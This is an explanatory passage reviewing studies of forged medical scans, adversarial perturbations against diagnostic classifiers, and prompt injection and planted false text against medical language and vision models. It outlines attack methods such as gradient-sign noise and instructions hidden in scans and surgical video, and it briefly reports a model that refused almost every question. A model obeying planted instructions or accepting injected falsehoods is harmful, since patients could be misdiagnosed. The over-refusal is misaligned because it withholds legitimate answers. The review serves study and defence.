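Years of practice seem to make little difference. RSNA reports no correlation between experience and accuracy among Tordjman's 17 radiologists. Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh also found none when they showed 20 generated and 10 real images to 182 radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. Familiarity with AI did not help either.

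Familiarity with the type of image helps somewhat. In Tordjman's experiment, musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, did significantly better than other radiologists. In the Edinburgh study, radiologists whose specialty matched the image were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the others, as EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* also reports. The gap was wider among beginners. PetaPixel's *Scientists Warns That AI Images May Cause Havoc in Medical Research* (2025) describes a test in which 816 German university students judged histology images (microscope pictures of tissue). Those who had seen such images before scored 70%, while those who hadn't scored 55%, barely above chance.

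Practice may help as well. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* (2022), nine cardiologists tried to identify synthetic maps of blood flow in the heart. None had heard of GANs, and they did no better than chance at first, but their rate of correct answers rose by about 20% on a second attempt. Tordjman's team has published its images with quizzes so that others can practise. Given what happened with the polyp pictures, though, training on GPT-4o's mistakes may help little against its successors.

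### False alarms

An accuracy score may not show whether readers can recognise forgeries, because a suspicious reader catches more of them simply by calling more images fake, including authentic ones. Researchers therefore have to compare how often readers call forged images fake with how often they call authentic images fake.

*Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) reports very poor results on this measure. The study used images from published laboratory research instead of patient scans. Some were western blots, which show proteins as dark bands, and others were photographs of tumours from animal experiments. The team used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 authentic images so that each appeared to show the opposite result. They then showed a mix of the originals and altered versions to 24 researchers with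 doctorates, all active peer reviewers familiar with such images.

The reviewers called 38.5% of the altered images and 38.5% of the authentic images fake, so their judgments did not distinguish between the two. Individual reviewers differed a lot in how suspicious they were, but their average accuracy was 50.5%.

In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), two neuroradiologists judged whether MRI images of pituitary tumours were real or synthetic. They accepted most images of both kinds as real, calling only 19.3% of the synthetic images and 16.7% of the real ones fake.

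The table compares these results with those of the Edinburgh study and of Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of one reader's suspicion, which is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Images | Readers | Forged images called fake | Authentic images called fake | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays generated from text | 4 radiologists | 56.1% | 7.6% | 7.4 |
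| Chest X-rays based on a real one | 4 radiologists | 34.0% | 7.6% | 4.5 |
| Generated CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray | 182 radiologists | 75.0% | 16.6% | 4.5 |
| Synthetic MRI of the pituitary | 2 neuroradiologists | 19.3% | 16.7% | 1.2 |
| Altered laboratory images | 24 researchers | 38.5% | 38.5% | 1.0 |

The radiologists in the first three rows clearly did better than chance. But if one scan in 100,000 is forged, as in the earlier invented example, a likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises the odds of forgery to only about 1 in 22,000. A hospital whose radiologists had a false-alarm rate of 7.6% would have to investigate about 7,600 authentic scans for every 100,000 it read, and would still miss most of the altered ones. A radiologist's suspicion is a reasonable basis for checking other evidence, such as an earlier scan, but it is too weak to justify rejecting an image.

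### How far the experiments apply to hospitals

Forgeries made up half the images in Tordjman's experiment, two-thirds in the Edinburgh study and 80% in Wang and colleagues' study. These proportions make raw accuracy misleading. Wang's four radiologists were right 54.5% of the time overall, but calling every image synthetic would have scored 80%. Wang's readers did not know how many images were synthetic, but people who keep seeing odd pictures probably become more willing to call the next one fake. In a hospital where forgeries are rare, radiologists would presumably raise fewer false alarms and also catch fewer forgeries.

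The Edinburgh study had 182 radiologists but only 20 generated images across several types of scan, and a large number of readers doesn't make up for a small number of images. One fake head CT was so convincing that only 24% of the radiologists recognised it. A few images like that could account for much of the gap between CT, where the radiologists identified 70% of the fakes, and X-rays, where they identified 91%. AuntMinnie reports that the differences between scan types were not statistically significant, but gives a p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant.

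Test results also depend on who makes the forgeries and how they choose them. Luo and colleagues needed five to ten attempts per image on average and discarded the failures. A fraudster would do the same, so the test is fair to the reviewers, but it does not show how often the generator succeeds. Other tests come from developers who hope their images will pass as real. For example, *High-Fidelity Synthesis of Temporomandibular Joint Cone-Beam Computed Tomography Images* (2026) reports that experts could not reliably identify its generator's scans of the jaw joint, but the experts were two dentists.

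Readers have not always done better against older generators. In 2022, Prezja, Paloneva and colleagues reported in *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* that 15 specialists sorted real and generated knee X-rays with 61% accuracy. Tordjman's radiologists did better against a newer generator. The images, readers and instructions all differed, so these studies show no clear trend over time.

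Most of these experiments also gave the readers an easier job than they would have in a hospital, because they only had to judge whether images were real. A working radiologist has to make a diagnosis, often under time pressure, and has no particular reason to think about forgery. Only CT-GAN's blind trial and the first phase of Tordjman's experiment came close to those conditions.

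## How do tiny changes to an image mislead diagnostic software?

Unlike a forged scan, an adversarial example can look identical to the original and still reverse a program's diagnosis. The program combines small amounts of evidence from a great many pixels, so an attacker who knows how much each pixel counts can make thousands of invisible changes that all push the result in the same direction.

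### A linear classifier

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. This sum is the score, w·x, where x is the list of pixel values and w is the list of weights. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%.

Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε (epsilon). To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score upwards, and none cancels another:

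largest possible change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 values, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and ε is 0.01, or 1% of the range from black to white, the score can move by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, which is about 1.5. A score of −1 means a 27% probability of cancer. Adding 1.5 raises the score to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, which changes the answer from "no cancer" to "cancer".

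Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score. If each value rose or fell by 0.01 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically move by about 0.004. A classifier can therefore work well on grainy images and still be easy to attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that even if each pixel can change only by a fixed amount, the total effect grows with the number of pixels. When they altered images of handwritten 3s and 7s, the error rate of a linear classifier that told them apart rose from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were large enough to see, but people could still read the digits.

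### Finding the right change in a neural network

A neural network has no single list of weights that applies to every image, so the attacker has to solve a more general problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

Here f is the model, x the image, y the correct label and δ the change. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead changes the image to increase the loss, without changing the weights.

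Both use the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each value changes. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

This gives exactly the worst possible change for the linear classifier above, but only an approximation for a network, because a network's gradient changes as the image does. The iterative method, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. It recalculates the gradient after each step and pulls back any value that has moved further than ε from its original value. This takes longer but usually finds a more damaging change.

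Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts the simple version of this explanation. A typical network follows a different linear rule in each of many small regions, and the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed more of these regions than a path in a random direction. *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging* (2024) summarises another explanation, that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. Both explanations can be partly right. Linearity explains how small changes add up, and a model may give weight to such faint patterns because they help predict the label.

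### Experiments on medical classifiers

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, which are needed to calculate the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't inspect the target model, but can calculate the change on a substitute and try it on the target. This often works because models trained for similar tasks depend on similar patterns. In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues suspected that medicine was especially vulnerable because most developers started from the same few networks, already trained on everyday photographs.

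They used one such network, ResNet-50, to build three separate classifiers for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They attacked each classifier with faint noise, calculated separately for every image by the iterative method, and with a visible patch that could go anywhere on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches from ordinary medical images of the wrong class. The table gives the share of images that each model classified correctly.

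| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint noise, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint noise, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Calculated patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

An accuracy of zero is far worse than guessing, and the models' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%. The black-box results are less impressive than they look, because the substitute had the same architecture as the target, and an attacker facing a commercial product would know less. The team also didn't ask doctors to read the altered images, so it didn't measure how the noise affected people.

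Han, Hu and colleagues did make that comparison in *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (*Nature Medicine*, 2020), first released as the preprint *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019). An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The team used 8,528 short single-lead recordings, the kind smartwatches make. A network classified them as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms or noise, with 88% accuracy.

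The usual iterative method left square steps in the trace that no heart would produce, so the team smoothed the changes by averaging them over neighbouring moments. The smoothed changes altered the network's answer for 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly. Two specialists then compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces and judged, on average, that 246.5 pairs showed the same class of rhythm. When the specialists tried to pick the altered trace in each pair, they were right 95% of the time with the square steps but only 62% with the smooth version, compared with 50% for guessing.

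Han and colleagues also found that adversarial examples are not rare. They made 1,000 variations of one altered trace by adding a little random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. They think clinicians are harder to mislead because clinicians look at coarse features, such as the time between heartbeats, which small changes barely affect.

### Foundation models

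Many newer systems are built on foundation models, which developers train on huge collections of images and then reuse for many tasks. An attack on a foundation model could affect every product that uses it. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculated a single noise pattern that an attacker could add to any microscope image of tissue. The calculation used one model, 900 images and about 13 minutes of computing.

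The pattern reduced that model's accuracy at recognising nine types of tissue to 12.3%, about the same as guessing. It also reduced the accuracy of models that were not used to calculate it, including Virchow2 (from 97.2% to 25.5%) and Prov-GigaPath (from 96.4% to 48.7%). Random noise of the same strength had a negligible effect, as expected from the arithmetic of the linear classifier.

The team believes that independently trained models have learned similar internal representations of tissue, which the pattern disrupts. Changes calculated for a particular image were stronger but did not work on other images. They cut accuracy from 97.4% to zero on the images they were made for, while accuracy on unseen images stayed at 95%.

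There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The pattern could change a pixel value by up to 20 steps out of 255, about 8% of the range. The team describes the result as almost indistinguishable from the original, but reports no test of whether pathologists could tell them apart. The team also classified small tiles of tissue, whereas a pathologist diagnoses from a whole slide. On a second collection of images, from other organs, accuracy fell by only about 20%.

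Vision-language models have the same weakness. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) trained a small one to answer questions about eight kinds of medical image. It answered 95.4% of questions correctly with unaltered images, but only 26.1% when the iterative method had altered them. Without the medical training, the same model's accuracy fell from 78% to 59.5%. The training therefore made the model more accurate on ordinary images but much less accurate on altered ones.

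The weights of large commercial models are secret, so an attacker has to calculate changes on an open model and rely on them also misleading the commercial one. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) calculated changes on four openly available models and tested them on six others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They altered only the background of each scan, not the diseased area. Their score, from 0 to 1, combined how far the answers shifted towards a wrong but plausible diagnosis, as graded by another language model, with how similar the image still looked. The most vulnerable open model scored 0.67 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.41. These scores don't show how many diagnoses would have been wrong. The human check was also small, with three medical interns rating 30 images of each kind under a senior doctor's supervision.

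Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models which reason step by step resist attacks better, because two such models had lower scores. Pramana and colleagues' results support this only weakly. Reasoning raised accuracy under attack from 82.3% to 84.5% in models they trained to resist attacks. In models without that training, accuracy was about 25% with reasoning and 26% without it.

Ordinary image degradation can also cause models to fail, without any attack. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested medical and general models with 40 kinds of such degradation. Question-answering accuracy fell by less than 20% in the medical models but by 54% in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

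### Compression, resizing and access to the file

Hospitals often compress and resize images before software analyses them, which can destroy faint noise added by an attacker. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) describes experiments by Dziugaite and colleagues in which JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, made attacks less effective. Shin and Song later included the compression step in the gradient calculation and obtained noise that survived it. An attacker who knew how a hospital resized its images could presumably do the same with that step.

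Stronger compression isn't a solution, because it also removes detail that the model needs. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested software for spotting AI-generated pictures and found that light compression helped slightly against attacks, while heavier compression did more harm than good. Ghosh and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning images, one based on compression. The grade for attack success on one open model fell from 0.75 to about 0.51, so much of the effect remained.

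An attacker can avoid this cleaning by altering the file after compression, which may even make the attack stronger. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that the one-step method reduced a classifier's accuracy on small everyday pictures to 23.4% without compression, and to 8.5% when the noise was added after compression. Compressing images at the scanner would therefore do little to protect a hospital if an intruder could still alter them on the way to the diagnostic program.

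An attacker generally needs access to the digital file to add faint noise calculated for one image. The noise would probably not survive printing and rescanning, which blur and shift every pixel. However, Finlayson and colleagues cite experiments outside medicine in which adversarial examples worked on physical objects. Their own patches are more durable because they calculated them for many positions, sizes and rotations. They point out that someone could build such a patch into a camera's optics without touching the files.

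Making the smooth ECG changes also requires access to the data. *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020) describes this requirement as a serious obstacle to a real attack. Attackers may be able to get around it, since *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, 2021) describes hardware that injects such changes into a sensor's readings.

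### How adversarial examples differ from forged scans

An adversarial example exploits the model's decision rule, so the model misreads a scan that a competent radiologist can still read correctly. If someone has forged a convincing tumour, however, "cancer" is the correct reading of the forged scan, and even a perfect model would give it.

Researchers sometimes call forged images adversarial too. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) use the term for mammograms they altered with a GAN, which inserted or removed cancerous tissue, much as Mirsky and colleagues did with lungs. Their dataset had 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. Their diagnostic model correctly classified 363 of the 438 authentic test images, but its answer changed on 251 of those 363 (69.1%) after the alterations. Removing a cancer changed the answer in 42 of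 44 cases, and adding one did so in 209 of 319.

Another of the team's results suggests that the model was responding to what the pictures showed, although the team describes this as the model being fooled. The researchers measured how well the model separated cancers from healthy breasts on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 on the authentic mammograms and 0.94 on the altered ones, with added cancers counted as cancers and removed ones as healthy. Its output therefore matched the forgeries better than it matched the real diagnoses.

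Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged which images were real. They gave no diagnoses, so the study can't show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. Halfway through, they studied 100 pairs of original and altered images with the differences displayed alongside. The table shows their results before and after this training.

| Experience | Altered images recognised | Authentic images recognised | All images judged correctly |
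|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

Some of the five readers caught more altered images after the training, so Zhou and colleagues consider it promising, but only one reader became more accurate overall. The radiologist with 13 years of experience mostly became more suspicious, and rejected or doubted half of the authentic images.

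Some attacks fall between the two types. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays so that a classifier would fail. The changes look like normal variation in X-rays rather than added noise, and the team warns that defences such as smoothing and compression may not work against them. Clinicians' readings stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in a test with one disease, but for only 73.8% in a test with many. Where their readings changed, the generator had probably altered the visible signs of disease, which makes those images closer to forgeries.

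A doctor who disagrees with a model misled by faint noise may still not recognize the attack. Finlayson and colleagues' skin classifier was wrong on about one in eight unaltered images, so the doctor would reasonably assume an ordinary error. If software decides alone, as in the automated insurance checks that the researchers expect to become targets, no doctor checks the result.

### Training models to resist

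The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly calculate adversarial examples against the current model, give them the correct labels, and train the model on them. They choose the weights that minimise the loss under the worst change within ε, instead of the loss on the original image.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training on a network that recognised handwritten digits. The network's error rate on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%. Adversarial training also made the network slightly more accurate on ordinary digits.

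Protecting medical models against altered images has reduced their accuracy on unaltered ones. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of Pramana and colleagues' model under attack from 26.1% to 82.3%, but lowered it on unaltered images from 95.4% to 92.8%. That increased the error rate on unaltered images from 4.6% to 7.2%, or about 470 more wrong answers on the 17,662 test questions. If all errors count equally, the trained model gives more correct answers overall only when attackers have altered more than about 4.5% of the images. Few hospitals are likely to face that many altered images. However, the calculation ignores an attacker's ability to choose the patient and the error, which might justify the loss of accuracy for some uses. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical trade-off, because protection against a possible attack may mean missing real disease.

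It is also unclear whether the protection extends to other attacks, because Pramana and colleagues tested only the iterative method, which they had also used in training. Han and colleagues warn that adversarial training can't protect against methods not yet invented, and recommend mathematical proof instead.

Certified robustness provides such a proof for one image at a time. In randomised smoothing, the version that Pramana and colleagues describe, software runs the model on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. If that answer comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

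R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the random noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. R limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

This guarantee may cover only very small changes. In a hypothetical case where σ is a quarter of the range from black to white, and the model gives the leading answer 90% of the time and the runner-up 10%, R is 0.32. The change in the linear example, 0.01 to each of 150,528 values, has a total size of 3.9, twelve times R. If a change is spread evenly over the image, the guarantee covers about a fifth of one grey step per value. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee, but the model would then have to diagnose from a very noisy image. The method also takes a lot of computation because the model must run many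 times on each image. Pramana and colleagues say that applying it to large models at a realistic medical workload remains unsolved.

Neither defence helps against a convincing forged scan. Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same result when an image changes slightly and its correct label stays the same. A forger who adds a nodule makes large changes in one place, and the altered image does show a nodule. The software calculates a certificate for whatever image it receives, so a certificate for a forged scan guarantees only that small further changes will not alter the "cancer" result.

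## What do medical language models do with false or planted text?

An attacker can often mislead a model that reads text with words alone, without calculating changes to pixels. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise the record of the woman with the cough. If an intruder adds a false entry about an old lung operation, and the summary attributes the nodule to scarring, the model has treated a false statement as a fact about the patient. If the intruder adds a command to leave out the lungs, and the summary omits the nodule, the model has followed text in its data as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

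Both failures have the same cause. A language model processes a single sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and, in a vision-language model, small patches of an image. The developer's standing instructions, the doctor's question, the patient's notes and any guideline from a database all go into that sequence. Markers show where one part ends and the next begins, but the model has learned to treat the parts differently only from examples, and nothing in its calculations forces it to do so. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) write in *What the model knows but does not say* that such models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The sequence also carries no reliable record of who wrote what, so a doctor's entry and an intruder's can look identical.

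The fixes probably differ, though. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in a patient's notes, because it rarely needs to follow any. They can't solve the problem of false information by training it to reject what is in the notes, because it needs that information to do its job.

### False facts and false advice

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short case descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. Six models gave 5,400 answers. Without a warning, they elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed to discourage such errors cut the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the models' "temperature", which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero made no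 significant difference, which fits the idea that the errors come from accepting the premise rather than from chance.

Omar's group next used real hospital records, in a study that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in February 2026. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of discharge notes, which hospitals write when patients leave, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. The team also used 140 health myths from social media and a set of simulated cases. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' hospital.

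The announcement describes a study of nine models and more than a million prompts. Summaries of the published paper, including one in the article *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, give 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, which are probably correct.

Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of cases when it appeared in a discharge note, compared with 8.9% for the Reddit myths. They did so even though they had been prompted to look for false information. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The gap between notes and myths doesn't establish this, because the claims themselves also differed. People have debunked popular myths many times online, and the models may have learned the rebuttals.

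Rewording the same claim is a fairer test. The models accepted the claim more often when the prompt added that an experienced doctor had confirmed it, but acceptance fell from nearly a third to about an eighth when the prompt added that many people agreed.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements in this study, compared with 53% in the earlier one. The two studies used different material, but some of the improvement may have come from asking the model to look for errors, which resembles open reading by a radiologist. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable weights) accepted more than 45% of the false statements on average, while those with over 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. Medical training did not reliably make models cautious. One medical model accepted no false statements, but it refused to answer almost every question.

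Newer models have the same weakness. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible false claim supporting one wrong answer to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Knowing more medicine didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the original questions, at 83.5%, but changed 65% of its correct answers to wrong ones when the false claims were added, compared with 36% for GPT-5.4 with moderate reasoning.

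The team assigned each claim's apparent source at random. Claims attributed to a patient overturned 18.5% of correct answers, compared with 65.2% for plain statements and 69.5% for claims attributed to a guideline or hospital document. An official source therefore added little to a claim's effect, while attribution to a patient greatly reduced it. An intruder with access to the record would have no reason to write as the patient.

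Some of these errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. Clinicians and clinical researchers reviewed 89 questions and judged that the original answer was still correct after the added claim in 84% of them. They also found that 38% of the model responses they reviewed were wrong, had used the false claim and could cause serious harm. But the sample probably over-represents failures, because 84% of all the responses they reviewed were wrong, well above the usual failure rate.

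An attacker has more opportunities to mislead a model in a conversation than in a single prompt. According to *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, misleading context over several turns cut Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on medical exam questions from 91.2% to as low as 13.5%. Background information often lowered accuracy more than direct suggestions of a wrong answer.

### False guidelines

Many medical systems let a model fetch guidelines before it answers, so false text can also enter through those guidelines. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues gave 21 models 500 hospital cases, each with two versions of a guideline excerpt, one authentic and one with a single harmful change. When asked to pick the more trustworthy version, the models chose the altered one 40.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

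Much of this was a preference for the first excerpt, which the models chose in 72.7% of decisions. They were 82.3% accurate when the altered version came second and 36.7% accurate when it came first. GPT-4o-mini chose the first excerpt 96% of the time.

The models were good at spotting excerpts marked as outdated (93% correct) but bad at detecting deleted drug-safety warnings (42%). Eleven of the 21 models scored exactly 40% on the deleted warnings. Always choosing the first of the two excerpts would give that score if the altered one came first in 24 of the 40 cases. These models probably did not distinguish between the excerpts, because a missing warning, like an erased tumour, leaves nothing to examine.

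The paper's abstract gives a failure rate of 54% to 62% for safety-critical changes, but the supplement's table gives 46% to 58%. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, was right 78.2% of the time overall, compared with 63.8% for GPT-4.1 and 44.0% for the oldest, Mixtral. The task may have been easier than it would be in a hospital, where a working system would be less likely to have the authentic text beside the altered one.

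### Planted instructions in scans and surgical video

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether planted text could make a model overlook a cancer. The researchers used 18 images of confirmed, visually obvious cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy. In 594 attacks, they placed an instruction in the typed request or in an image. The table gives the share of cancers each model missed.

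| Model | Without planted text | With planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The team needed neither access to the models' weights nor a substitute model, so this attack takes far less skill than calculating an adversarial example. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, text that people would easily overlook worked about as well as large, obvious text. The planted instructions worked on all six kinds of image. The 594 attacks were variations on only 18 images, so the exact rates are less certain than they would be with 594 separate images. Even without an attack, the models missed many obvious cancers, so none of them was fit to diagnose patients.

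In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested models on eight surgical tasks, such as detecting bleeding, finding polyps and spotting needles or gauze, using 100 short video clips. They planted misleading text in the typed prompt or on the video itself, where it appeared briefly or throughout. The table gives the share of correct answers.

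| Model | No planted text | Briefly, at the start of the video | Throughout the video | In the typed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes warned that text didn't fit the rest of the video, but it still gave wrong answers half the time when the text stayed on screen. A surgeon would presumably notice such text. In a smaller test on bleeding, less conspicuous text still misled the models, though usually less.

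The planted text in the bleeding test stated a false finding but gave no command, so the models could have failed just by treating it as true. The text caused errors both when it falsely reported bleeding and when it falsely denied it. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.03 when the text reported bleeding.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated an attacker who alters patients' messages to a chatbot. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, gave the unsafe recommendation the attacker wanted in 102 of 108 trials, compared with 4 of 108 when the messages were unaltered. The team then tried to get larger models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. They succeeded in all five attempts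 with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Separating instructions from data would not have stopped this attack, because the planted text arrived as part of the patient's own message.

All the commercial models in these experiments now have successors. The newest models studied, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, came out in February and March 2026, and researchers tested them only on false claims in text. The failure rates for planted instructions in medical images come from even older models, so they are a poor guide to how often a model from late 2026 would fail.

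### Pen marks on pathology slides

Text can mislead a model even when nobody intends it to. Pathologists often write on glass slides to mark a tumour or record a count of lymph nodes. For *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues asked five German pathology institutes to check at least 100 cases each. Pen marks appeared on 18.1% of the slides, and two-thirds of those had readable text.

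The team gave Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o slides with a correct label, a misleading label or no label. The models had to judge how far a bowel tumour had spread, count the lymph nodes containing cancer or identify a mutation in thyroid cancer. Without a label, their average accuracy on these tasks was 52%, 31% and 64%. With correct labels, the two Claude models were right every time and GPT-4o 84% of the time. With misleading labels, all three models scored 0%.

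Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the thyroid mutation correctly on 93% of unlabelled slides, but a misleading label made it wrong every time. There is some justification for relying on labels, since a pathologist's note is usually right and these models were generally poor at reading tissue. A second test added the logo of an invented cancer centre to each slide. Models named the right organ in 90% to 100% of cases when the logo matched the tissue, but in only 0% to 9% when a prostate cancer slide carried an ovarian cancer centre's logo, or the reverse.

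The researchers also asked the models to flag anything suspicious. Misleading labels led to significantly more flags only in the mutation task, so a hospital could not have relied on the models to report the conflict.

### Warnings, supervisors and reasoning

The easiest defence is to add a warning to the prompt. A Mount Sinai-led study from September 2026 tested short safety reminders on 20 models with freely available weights. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* describes the unsafe orders the models received, such as to skip follow-up blood tests to save work. The reminders reduced harmful choices in 19 of the 20 models, according to Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. The table compares this result with other tests of added instructions.

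| Test | Failure | Without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, six models | Elaborated on an invented detail | 66% | 44% |
| Market Business News, 20 models | Chose a harmful action | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Clusmann and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Missed a cancer after a planted instruction | 64.8% | 27.8% |
| Pen-mark study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wrong answer with a misleading label or logo | 97.2% | 93.5% |
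| Pen-mark study, GPT-4o | Wrong answer with a misleading label or logo | 100% | 100% |

In the cancer test, telling the models to answer ethically significantly improved only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the pen-mark study, telling the models to look only at the tissue made no significant difference when the labels were misleading. Zhou, Zou and colleagues also warned three newer models that added medical information might be false. The warning cut 10 to 14 percentage points from the share of correct answers that the false claims overturned, but many errors remained. A warning is easy to add, so developers may as well include one, but none of these results would justify relying on it.

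Clusmann's cancer study also tested a second copy of the model as a supervisor, which received the image and the first answer with instructions to look for malicious content. This didn't solve the problem for three of the four models. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) notes that the supervisor's likely weakness is that it processes the same image, so the planted text can mislead it too.

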